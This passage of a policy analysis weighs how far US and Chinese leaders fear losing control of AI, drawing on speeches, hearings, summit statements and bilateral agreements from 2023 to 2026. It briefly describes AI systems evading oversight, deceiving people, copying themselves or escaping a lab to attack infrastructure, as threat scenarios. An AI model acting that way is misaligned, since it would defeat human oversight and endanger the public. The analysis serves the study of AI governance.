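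Invented numbers can again illustrate how much the keynote should change an observer's mind. Suppose 40% of leaders who feared catastrophic loss of control would have put such a phrase into a speech like this one, and 20% of leaders without the fear would have done so too, because their speechwriters had picked it up from experts or wanted to please foreign scientists. An observer who saw a 30% chance that Xi had this fear would then raise it to about 46%. A routine speech would justify a smaller change, but the word was new for Xi on this subject. His repetition of the human-control line to Trump in September added almost no further evidence.

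### The room given to risk, and who was listening

Risk takes up one sentence of the January speech and less than a tenth of the speech to scientists. The English text of the keynote has about 1,300 words, and by a rough count around 15% of them concern risk or safety. Xi devotes more of the speech to growth, open source, help for developing countries and the founding of WAICO. On 8 July he mentioned AI six times, four of them as an achievement, an opportunity or a research priority.

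The share of the remarks devoted to risk rose between January and mid-July, but so did the number of foreigners in the audience. It is hard to tell whether the later date or the change in audience explains the increase. The whole record has the same problem, as the table shows.

| Statement | Main audience | Danger named |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission, May 2023 | Party | None |
| Zhang Jun, July 2023 | UN Security Council | AI that people can't halt |
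| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Belt and Road governments | AI outside human control, false information |
| Li Qiang, January 2024 | Davos | Machines controlling people |
| Third Plenum, July 2024 | Party | None |
| Ding Xuexiang, January 2025 | Davos | Disorderly competition between countries |
| Politburo session, April 2025 | Party | New risks, unspecified |
| Li Qiang, July 2025 | Chinese and foreign guests | Risks that need balancing with growth |
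| Politburo session, January 2026 | Party | Technology out of control, ethical breakdown, data abuse |
| Xi to scientists, July 2026 | Scientists and officials | A "double-edged sword" effect |
| Xi's keynote, July 2026 | Foreign guests and the Chinese public | Loss of control, misuse |

Until 2026, Chinese leaders said only to foreign audiences that AI itself might escape human control, as sceptics would expect. But the orders came from party meetings. Zhang's remark about halting machines led to nothing he could enforce, while the Third Plenum's half-sentence about supervision bound every ministry. Party documents are also usually terse, and the public summary of January's closed session was milder than the text *Qiushi* later printed. The lack of alarming language in party summaries is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that leaders are unworried.

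Foreign audiences don't always hear about danger either. When Xi spoke to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea in November 2025, he began with the "new horizons" that AI was opening for humanity. The Associated Press took a similar message from the 2026 keynote. Its report, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026), stressed cooperation and Xi's objections to American security restrictions.

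State television, however, presented the danger to viewers at home. On the day of the keynote, it released a short clip under the headline that AI must always remain under human control. The accompanying text covers the second observation but leaves out the complaint about national security. If the human-control message were meant only for foreign audiences, editors would have had no reason to choose it over the 5,000 training places or the trillion-yuan AI industry.

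The explanations that followed were milder. One of the four questions in the keynote was how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics. A week later, the People's Daily overseas edition discussed that question in an article about students who hand in essays written by AI and lose the habit of thinking. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University wrote about the keynote for Beijing Review, a state magazine for foreigners. The risks named in the published summary of Jiang's article (2026) are data security, cyberattacks and the development gap. Neither commentator seems to have had instructions to emphasize *shikong*.

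## What American leaders have said about loss of control

American leaders talk about AI in interviews, hearings and social media posts as well as in prepared speeches, so the record is much fuller than China's and much less consistent. Biden's officials listed runaway AI as one of several dangers. Trump has called it a hoax, while some members of Congress from both parties have described it as a real possibility.

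### Biden and his officials, 2023 to 2025

In May 2023, Biden told the heads of AI companies that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", without saying what the danger was. He came closer to describing loss of control at the UN General Assembly that September, when he said that people must govern the technology, "not the other way around". Chinese Premier Li Qiang said almost the same thing at Davos four months later, and neither remark included any commitments.

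Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press in October 2023 that Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, heard cloned voices, and watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine. Reed said that if the president wasn't already concerned about what could go wrong, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. The story suited the White House, which was promoting Biden's new executive order on AI, and the order mentioned models that could evade human control through deception. But speechwriters rarely invent that sort of detail, and it suggests that runaway AI was one of the things that bothered Biden, along with fake images and voices.

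On 1 November 2023, the first day of Britain's AI safety summit, Vice President Harris gave a speech in London about what people call the existential threats of AI. Her examples, cyberattacks and biological weapons designed with AI, were both misuse. She then applied the term to an old man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, asking, "is that not existential for him?" Someone preoccupied with human extinction would be unlikely to use the word that way, although Harris was also answering critics who thought that talk of distant catastrophe distracted from present harm.

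Officials used stronger language towards the end of Biden's term. In November 2024 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, told a meeting of government AI safety institutes in San Francisco that it wasn't smart to advance as fast as possible just because one could. In January 2025, just before leaving office, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, told Axios that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America came out ahead. In his farewell address that month, Biden warned that AI without safeguards could threaten Americans' rights, privacy, work and defence, and said that America, not China, must lead in developing it.

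Sullivan has continued to make the argument since leaving office, though he has less to gain from it. In an interview carried by PBS, he described an earlier agreement with Beijing as fairly low-hanging fruit and said that further steps to reduce AI risk should be near the top of the agenda when Trump and Xi met in 2026. As a former official, he can speak more freely but can no longer commit the government.

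### Vance and Sacks

Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future "by hand-wringing about safety". He also advised governments to be suspicious when a large company asks for safety rules, since the rules might mostly benefit the company. He added that he was not dismissing all safety concerns, a remark that people who quote the speech tend to leave out. Vance was there partly to attack European regulation of American companies, so the speech is better evidence of his views on that regulation than on losing control of AI.

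Three months later, Vance was more revealing in an interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times. He said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters in which AI systems escape human control within a few years. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if China didn't pause too, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese-run AI. He didn't dismiss the scenario, which is some evidence that he took the danger seriously, and his answer is fairly strong evidence that he feared China more. He also volunteered other worries, mainly about how chatbots and apps were affecting the way people form relationships.

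David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued against predictions of doom in August 2025. He wrote that pessimists had expected one company's model to improve itself, leave the others far behind and quickly become godlike, but that the leading models had clustered at similar levels. Competition among similar models does make it less likely that a single company or system will dominate, but it is weaker evidence that people will keep control of any of the models. Sacks's point about self-improvement has also become weaker. By September 2026, ABC News reported, Dario Amodei was citing AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI as a reason to slow down.

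Sacks said on a podcast in the autumn of 2025 that George Orwell had described the biggest risk of AI better than the *Terminator* films had. He meant that governments could use AI to control what people know. The Chinese Communist Party worries instead about losing that kind of control, but neither fear depends on AI disobeying people.

Sacks later spoke more about the pessimists than about their predictions. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), he attributed the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. When the warnings multiplied in September 2026, he and his podcast co-hosts suggested they were a coordinated "psyop" connected with the election season and with competition from open-source AI. A leader who kept hearing this explanation would have little reason to study the warnings.

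### Trump before and during September 2026

Trump's early remarks about AI were mixed, although Basu writes that he has been an AI accelerationist from the start. In February 2024 he told Fox Business that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there", though he was complaining mainly about a fake video in which he seemed to endorse a product. That June he mentioned on a podcast that some people said AI would take over the human race, called the technology alarming, and said America had to lead in it. So Trump had heard of the idea of an AI takeover more than two years before he called it a hoax, and he didn't reject it at the time.

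By September 2026 Trump had also heard concerns about loss of control from people who build AI. According to ABC News, he and Sam Altman met on the sidelines of the Republican midterm convention in Dallas a few days before Altman backed a slower pace of AI development. Nobody has said what they discussed.

Trump rejected calls for AI safety rules three times in three days, according to Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. His earlier remarks were milder than his later ones. On 13 September he played down the risks and refused to slow development, but said that guardrails could be added, according to Ingham (2026), in *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits*. He published six "hoax" posts on 14 September. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, quotes Trump as calling himself "the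 Hoax Buster" and ridiculing the idea that robots "will be marching into our Cities". He said the scare was wilder than the investigation into his links with Russia and the "Global Warming Scam". The same day he told a technology conference by speakerphone that the robots would not be taking over.

Marching robots are easier to laugh at than the danger Amodei had described in his essay two days earlier, a swarm of AI agents that might take over the internet. Trump's posts don't address that danger. He did write that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which suggests he doesn't think advanced AI is harmless. But he presented the company as the threat and himself as the protection, so the statement fits a fear of what companies might do with AI better than a fear of AI itself.

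Basu suggests that Trump likes AI for several reasons, including the booming stock market, the visible construction of data centres and power plants, and the technology billionaires competing for his attention. The safety campaign also gave him a familiar opponent, an elite telling him no. These motives would have pushed him towards the word "hoax" whether or not he had private doubts, so the word is weaker evidence of his private views than its vehemence suggests.

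Trump kept to the same line as Xi's visit approached. On 21 September he again scoffed at people who expected robots to attack, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026). On 24 September he posted that he wanted AI kept "exactly where it is". The two presidents jointly addressed the warnings for the first time that day, as The Business Times noted. In front of the cameras, only Xi talked about human control, while Trump spoke of focusing on common interests. During the visit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report. He wouldn't need that reason if he thought the danger was imaginary.

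### "I don't mind guardrails"

Trump's next notable remark came in an interview on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, broadcast on 8 November. The interviewer was again Ross Douthat. Asked whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China, Trump said the dangers were manageable. "I don't mind guardrails," he added, and said he was open to working with Democrats on them. But he did not want rules to put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) says it is unclear how far his openness goes.

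The claim that China has no AI rules is wrong, since China requires registration and security reviews. A president who believes it will naturally see any rules at home as a handicap. If someone corrected him, he would see less disadvantage in regulating AI, even if his view of the danger stayed the same.

The interview took place days after Republicans lost the Senate and the House, along with statewide offices in places such as Texas and Kansas, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). They lost more than 40 House seats and at least seven Senate seats, according to CBS News' *10 takeaways from Trump's 60 Minutes interview* (2026). AI data centres had been a major issue in the campaign. Trump would soon need Democratic votes for any AI law he wanted, and he was speaking to a national television audience instead of his own followers. These political circumstances alone would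 explain a friendlier tone.

Two days later Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, gave the administration's most careful statement on the subject. In prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, he said the two governments expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He said the coming talks were meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences.

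Bessent's remark about testing before release is relevant to what a system might do inside a laboratory, where loss of control is likely to begin, though testers also look for abilities that criminals could use. The phrase "human judgment" is vaguer. It could refer to an engineer who can halt a system, an officer who approves a strike, or, in arguments like Wen Ping's, a doctor who still thinks for herself. It also suits Beijing's vocabulary, which made it useful a week before a summit in China, with an audience that favours good relations. On 20 November, Bessent stressed to CNBC's financial audience the need to keep America's lead. He may sincerely believe in both caution and keeping the lead, since they conflict only when a precaution causes delay.

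### One disputed word in Shenzhen

On 19 November Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) that AI was "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements", and that "we have to be very careful in managing those bad elements". Media around the world reported two versions of his next sentence.

Reports of Trump's remarks at APEC differ on whether he opposed "robust" or "globalist" regulation of AI. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", his abbreviation for super intelligence. *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), from the Indian agency IANS, has the same words and attributes them to White House pool reports, which one journalist writes on behalf of the others.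 The Associated Press's *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) says that Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI. The headline of a report by the Turkish state agency, Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), also says that he opposed "globalist regulation".

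Trump probably said "globalist". It is one of his favourite insults, and a pool reporter typing quickly could have misheard it as "robust". If he opposed all robust regulation, he took back most of what he said to CBS, whereas opposing globalist regulation would only mean refusing to let foreigners write the rules. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, had been saying that at the United Nations since 2025. But Trump also rejected "anything to control and stifle" the technology in the same sentence, which leaves little room for strict rules at home either.

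Anadolu also reports that Trump said people must watch the technology and be very careful with it. That is more caution than he showed in September, but he did not say what the "bad elements" were, and they could be hackers, fake videos or lost jobs. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two presidents' positions that day, with Xi again calling for human control. However, both men were promoting AI to a room of trading partners, and in the parts of his APEC message that IANS quotes, Xi called AI an engine of growth and urged wider use of it.

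### Members of Congress

Some members of Congress have been much more specific than any president. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, held the best-known hearing on 16 May 2023, when Altman testified before their subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Blumenthal read out Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare".

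Hawley asked at the same hearing whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology, deliberately or not, to kill everyone. Both remarks are as much about people using a dangerous tool as about a tool that acts on its own. Blumenthal and Hawley seem to have learned more after the scientists testified that July, because their later bill mentions loss of control directly.

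Another Republican, Mitt Romney of Utah, said at a Senate hearing on technology and national security that September that he was among those more terrified than excited by AI. His fear seems to have been mostly about misuse, since the proposal he and three colleagues from both parties published the following April concentrated on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats.

Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked the clearest question about loss of control in June 2025, at a hearing of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. She asked witnesses whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of an advanced system and so create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said that nobody should release such AI, whether American or Chinese, until they knew it was safe.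 The hearing was about why American AI must lead, and Tokuda could easily have asked about Chinese espionage instead, so her question is better evidence of concern than the same question would be at a conference on AI safety.

That month, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, then one of the most right-wing Republicans in the House, opposed a plan to stop states from regulating AI. She said she would not vote for Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Her main objection was that Washington would override the states, and the Skynet reference may have been merely rhetorical.

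Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has moved furthest. In 2025 he told Gizmodo that knowledgeable people feared humans would be unable to control AI, and that this was not science fiction, but he was then focused mostly on jobs and the wealth of technology billionaires. In early December 2026, Newsweek reported, he called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again urged a pause and a ban on superintelligence. The speech carried little political risk, since his voters expect him to attack the largest technology companies. His emphasis on loss of control is better evidence that he believes the warnings than his hostility to the companies is, because he could have campaigned against them on jobs and electricity bills alone.

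These members' statements are very little evidence of what the hundreds who didn't speak think. Salon's *"Hoax": Trump dismisses AI concerns among bipartisan calls for regulation* (2026) described September's demand for rules as bipartisan, but RTL Today reported that Congress appeared deadlocked. Politicians can also want AI rules for reasons unrelated to losing control, such as protecting children or keeping data centres out of their districts.

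### Beliefs or audiences

It is doubtful that Trump changed his mind about the danger between September, when he called it a "hoax", and November, when he spoke of "guardrails" and "bad elements". He had already said on 13 September, the day before the "hoax" remark, that guardrails could be added, and he did not take the word "hoax" back in any of the November remarks. He considered himself the best guardrail, and when he told CBS that the risks were manageable, he was saying much the same as he had in September.

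Throughout the autumn Trump held that AI was overwhelmingly good, that he could handle whatever was wrong with it, and that he would accept no rule that helped China. He spoke of the conspiracy to his online followers and of guardrails to the national audience that had just voted against his party, and he told the foreign leaders in Shenzhen that he would not be governed by them. The differences in audience explain his changes in wording about as well as a change of mind would.

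Trump may nonetheless have begun to worry about losing control of AI. He rarely admits mistakes, so if he were worried, he would probably have spoken vaguely about careful management, as he did. It would take more specific evidence to show this, such as a remark of his own about an AI system that ignored its operators, or an instruction to the laboratories that his friends in the industry disliked.

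The AI incidents of summer 2026 made loss of control a mainstream political subject and gave worried politicians specific events to cite, but Trump still called the danger a hoax.

### Why fear is easier to see in Washington

Douthat could ask Vance directly whether the government would stop if AI got out of control, and Vance had to answer on the spot. No reporter can ask a member of the Politburo Standing Committee that question. An unprepared answer is harder to fake than a speech, and a hesitation like Vance's would not appear in China's official summary of a meeting.

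Disagreement among American politicians also makes their statements better evidence of what they believe. Some say that AI could escape control and others call this nonsense, so each has evidently made a choice, and an observer can consider what each risked by making it. After Trump described opponents of AI as "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers", a Republican who warned about runaway AI risked his anger, so such a warning would be stronger evidence of real concern than a Democrat's. In China, once Xi had used the word *shikong* ("loss of control") in a keynote, officials could repeat it safely and could hardly contradict it. Ten Chinese officials who repeat the warning may therefore represent one decision, whereas ten American senators probably represent several. An official's silence in Beijing may likewise only mean that the official is waiting for an approved phrase.

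This openness has drawbacks for observers. Senators want attention, and the most quotable fears attract it at hearings. There are also so many statements that anyone can compile an American list as one-sided as MIRI's Chinese one, full of either dread or ridicule. And the people who express their fears most openly, such as Tokuda, Sanders and Sullivan, don't run the executive branch. Outsiders can be more confident that Tokuda worries about losing control of AI than that Xi does, but she has only one vote in the House, while Xi can order Chinese laboratories to stop a training run.

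## What the two countries have signed or agreed together

An agreement can be better evidence than a speech, because both governments must accept the wording and each can later accuse the other of breaking it. But most of what Washington and Beijing have agreed about AI since 2023 commits neither government to anything the other could check.

### Bletchley and the summits after it

On 1 November 2023, China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The signatories said that the risks of the most advanced AI come from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic".

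The declaration comes closer to describing loss of control than any other text both governments have joined. It uses the engineers' term "alignment" and treats control and misuse as separate problems, so an official who signed it couldn't easily claim afterwards to have meant only hacking or disinformation. But its examples of the most worrying areas are cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and in all three the harm is usually caused by a person. A government that cared only about misuse could have signed without much discomfort.

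Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, represented China and stressed in his speech that countries of every size have an equal right to develop and use AI. Wu ranked well below the Politburo, although a vice minister would not have agreed to such a text without clearance from above. The American representatives were more senior and included Vice President Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

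The signatories promised to identify the risks they had in common, develop policies to deal with them, support a shared scientific effort and meet again, but they set no deadline and no test of whether they had kept these promises. Real commitments came on the second day, when a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before release. Beijing therefore gave up nothing by signing the declaration, and it gained a seat at a Western-led meeting in the year the G7 countries had started their own AI process without it.

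The Bletchley summit also led to the international scientific report on AI safety that Yoshua Bengio chairs. Both governments took part at first, but the Trump administration withheld its support from the 2026 edition, as Bengio confirmed to Time magazine. China stayed involved.

The later summits produced more statements, and the two countries did not always sign the same ones.

| Statement | United States | China | Passage on AI escaping human control |
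|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Joined | Joined | "Unintended issues of control" |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Joined | Attended, did not join | AI that evades oversight, deceives people or copies itself |
| Paris, February 2025 | Declined | Joined | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Joined | Joined | None |

The Seoul statement is the most specific of the four. In it, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union recognised that severe risks could come from AI able or inclined to evade human oversight, for instance by bypassing safeguards or copying itself without permission. China sent a representative to the ministers' meeting but did not sign the statement, and gave no detailed public reason. It may have disliked the wording, or joining another process it had not designed, since it prefers to deal with AI through the United Nations.

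The positions reversed in Paris nine months later. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed a mild statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States refused. Britain also refused, partly because it thought the text did too little about national security. The American and British complaints were nearly opposite, so it would be wrong to read every refusal as a lack of concern.

Both countries joined the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, along with more than 80 other countries and organisations. It deals mainly with access to AI, growth and skills, and its commitments are voluntary. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. He evidently saw no conflict between this position and the declaration.

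China and the United States also supported each other's resolutions on AI at the UN General Assembly in 2024. The American resolution, in March, was about safe and trustworthy AI, and the Chinese one, in July, was about helping developing countries build their own AI capabilities. Both were non-binding and excluded military uses.

The United States joined the strongest statement on loss of control under Biden and declined a far weaker one under Trump, so its decisions depended mostly on who was president. China's record fits a government that prefers agreements with broad participation and equal status. In May 2024 it did not join the most specific text about AI escaping control, which is modest evidence that Chinese leaders did not strongly fear this at the time. But that was more than two years before Xi first applied the word *shikong* (loss of control) to AI.

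### One day in Geneva

At a meeting near San Francisco in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, the diplomat responsible for relations with North America, led a Chinese delegation that included officials from the ministries and agencies for science, industry, economic planning and the internet.

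The two governments published separate summaries of their first official talks on AI, and no joint statement. The American side called the exchange candid and constructive, and said it had raised the misuse of AI, "including by" China. The Chinese side called it professional and constructive, and said it had objected sternly to American restrictions on Chinese AI. Neither summary lists loss of human control over AI as a topic, though the talks may have covered it.

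The Geneva talks required very little of either side. Each side could still have learned how well the other understood the danger, as Sheehan hopes will happen in technical talks. But one day was too short for that, and a delegation led by a regional diplomat was not ideal. Officials later spoke of a second round, but none took place before Biden left office.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

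The best-known agreement came on 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru, at the last meeting between Biden and Xi. They affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and agreed to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

Neither president signed anything. The statement exists only in the two governments' own summaries of the meeting, but the wording is nearly identical in both, which suggests that diplomats had negotiated it in advance. Such a close match is unusual. In the rest of the record from 2024 to 2026, the American and Chinese versions of what the leaders agreed about AI repeatedly differ.

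The United States, Britain and France had already made a broader promise in a paper for the 2022 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They pledged to keep human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match the pledge.

The Lima sentence covers only the decision to launch. A president might have ten minutes to respond to satellite software that reports incoming missiles, rates the warning as 98% certain and recommends an immediate launch. If the president gives the order, a human has made the decision and both leaders have kept their word. The 2022 pledge would also require people to be involved in producing the warning, because it is critical to informing the decision. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed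 that a computer's warning of five American missiles was false. If he had trusted the computer, a pledge about the final decision would not have helped.

GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* called the Lima agreement a big victory for Biden, after China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months. That resistance is the main reason to take the agreement seriously. China had suspended such talks that July in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, and it had long left the question of AI in nuclear command unanswered. Xi chairs the commission that commands the Chinese armed forces, so his word on this has more authority than anyone else's in China. His answer also sets a limit that Chinese officers and engineers can't openly cross.

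On the other hand, neither leader seems to have given up anything. The United States already had the same rule, which the Biden administration had written into a national security memorandum the month before. The Chinese Communist Party insists on commanding the military, and a leader who wouldn't trust a general with the decision to launch is unlikely to hand it to a computer. The statement required neither country to change its forces. It also has no means of verification, and one is hard to imagine. Satellites can count missile silos, but an inspector would have to read the other side's command software, which no nuclear power would allow.

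The Lima statement, even if sincere, is about who commands weapons. A launch system that worked exactly as its designers intended would violate it by firing without human approval, but an AI system that escaped from a laboratory and copied itself across the internet would not. People who distrust machines with missiles may also distrust them elsewhere, but a general who thought AI perfectly obedient could still fully support the statement.

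Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95% of leaders who feared catastrophic loss of control would agree to such a sentence, and that 85% of leaders without that fear would too. An observer who initially saw a 30% chance that the leaders had this fear would raise it to about 32%. The statement deserves its reputation in arms control, where it is useful to have a question settled, but it is almost no evidence that leaders fear losing control of AI.

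### An agreement to talk in Beijing

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 restarted the official conversation about AI. Before the trip, American officials told reporters they wanted to "see if we should establish a channel of communication on AI matters", according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). The article described the two countries' common interest as keeping each other from turning AI into a weapon and rogue systems from escaping control.

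Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Trump spoke afterwards of "standard guardrails" but did not name any, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the dialogue before Beijing did, The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development* notes. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed it on 19 May, four days after the visit ended, and added that the two AI powers should promote the technology's development as well as improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry did not name a risk, a date or an official in charge.

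Specialists reacted cautiously. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* discusses the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. Before the visit, Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) asked whether the two sides could get beyond a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation. They did not, and the procedure was not new, since Biden and Xi had agreed to the same thing in 2023.

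Before a Trump–Xi summit, McGuire predicted in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (Council on Foreign Relations) that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommended a narrow dialogue together with heavy pressure through export controls. An agreement only to talk can't show whether McGuire was right, because a government acting in bad faith would gladly agree to it. *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (News Times, 2026) reports that many policymakers in both countries fear that even a limit on AI's ability to help make biological weapons would let the other side race ahead, which might lead sincere governments to stop at talking too.

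### The incident channel

The Washington summit of September 2026 produced something more specific. The White House published its account on 25 September, and China's State Council followed a day later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which differ in small ways.

According to the American text, the two countries have already established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and will hold the next exchange "by November 2026". According to the Chinese text, they agree to establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and will hold the next exchange "in November 2026". Both texts include a bilateral communication channel for incidents, which the American text calls SI incidents and the Chinese text calls AI incidents.

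The White House reported that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". China's government did not adopt the new term in the text it published the next day. In China's summary of the November meeting, Xi still talks about *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese term for AI, and "super intelligence" (超级智能) appears only once, in the paraphrase of what Trump said. Either Xi never agreed to the change or he agreed to let Trump use whatever word he liked. If the two governments can't report the same outcome on vocabulary, their reports about harder questions need at least as much checking.

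The incident channel is the agreement between the two countries most relevant to AI escaping control. Bessent described it in November as a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and began breaking into Chinese power companies, it would look to the Chinese like an American attack. A quick call to explain that the agents were out of control, with technical details of how to block them, might prevent retaliation and limit the damage.

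In a comparable 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. That agreement specified which incidents a government had to report, but neither Washington nor Beijing has published a definition of an AI incident. Nor has either said who would answer the call or whether reporting is compulsory. Either government could therefore keep quiet about the escape of its own system without breaking any published rule.

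A communication channel also helps only if both sides are willing to use it. The two armed forces have had working telephone lines for years but have not always answered calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. CBS News reported that the two countries also agreed at the September summit to speed up work on military crisis communications.

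Setting up the channel required little sacrifice from either government, so it is weak evidence of fear. A government that used it to report an escaped system would be admitting to its main rival that one of its laboratories had failed, and probably revealing something about what that laboratory was building. Leaders who didn't think an escape was dangerous would rarely volunteer this information. An honest report of an incident that the other side had not yet noticed would therefore be better evidence than any of the agreements so far. No such report is publicly known, though a successful one might well stay secret.

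A government worried only about terrorists with AI, or about accidental war, would also want the channel. In China's summary of the September talks, Xi asks the two sides to exchange views on risks and benefits and jointly prevent AI from being abused, then calls for people to keep their *guankong* (管控) of the technology. The word combines "manage" and "control", and Chinese diplomats also use it for handling disagreements with Washington. Trump had posted that morning that he wanted to leave AI where it was, and claimed that this was "China's position also", according to Stan. Nothing in Xi's reported remarks supports that claim.

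CBS News noted that the Trump-Xi summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both sides had an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but had also described AI as valuable for global competition, which made aggressive joint action very difficult.

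### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a rule for military AI. AsiaOne quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Neither side should begin a "major military operation" unless a person takes part in the decision.

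The first covers every military decision, and the other two cover only major ones, but nobody has said which operations count as major. It is also unclear whether a human involved in a decision that the AI "makes" would choose, approve or merely watch. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

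On any likely reading, neither military would have to change much. News Times reported in the spring that American officials were boasting of AI that helped them choose targets in Iran, and that China had shown off drones designed to fly autonomously beside fighter jets. An officer who approves a list of several hundred targets in an afternoon is involved in the operation, and so is a pilot who leads a group of such drones. Both governments already had similar policies. An American directive has long required that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and China called in a 2021 position paper for weapons to stay under human control.

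In China's summary of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more on AI, guard against its safety risks (安全风险) and ensure that it always remains under human control (始终处于人类控制之下). The summary also covers Taiwan, trade, drugs, the return of illegal migrants and telephone fraud, but it does not mention military AI.

The omission has a few possible explanations. Beijing may treat military matters as separate from a friendly summary about trade and stability. It may not want to limit its options in a war over Taiwan, even vaguely. Or Xi may have repeated his usual line about human control, and the Americans may have taken it as a promise about weapons.

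The omission is more significant because China published the nuclear sentence from Lima in its own summary in 2024, so it is willing to confirm a limit on military AI when it has agreed to one. In May, the White House had also announced an agreement on North Korea that Beijing did not confirm. Bessent probably reported something Xi really said or accepted, but it is much less likely that the two governments negotiated a text. Until Beijing confirms one, the agreement is best treated as the American account of a conversation.

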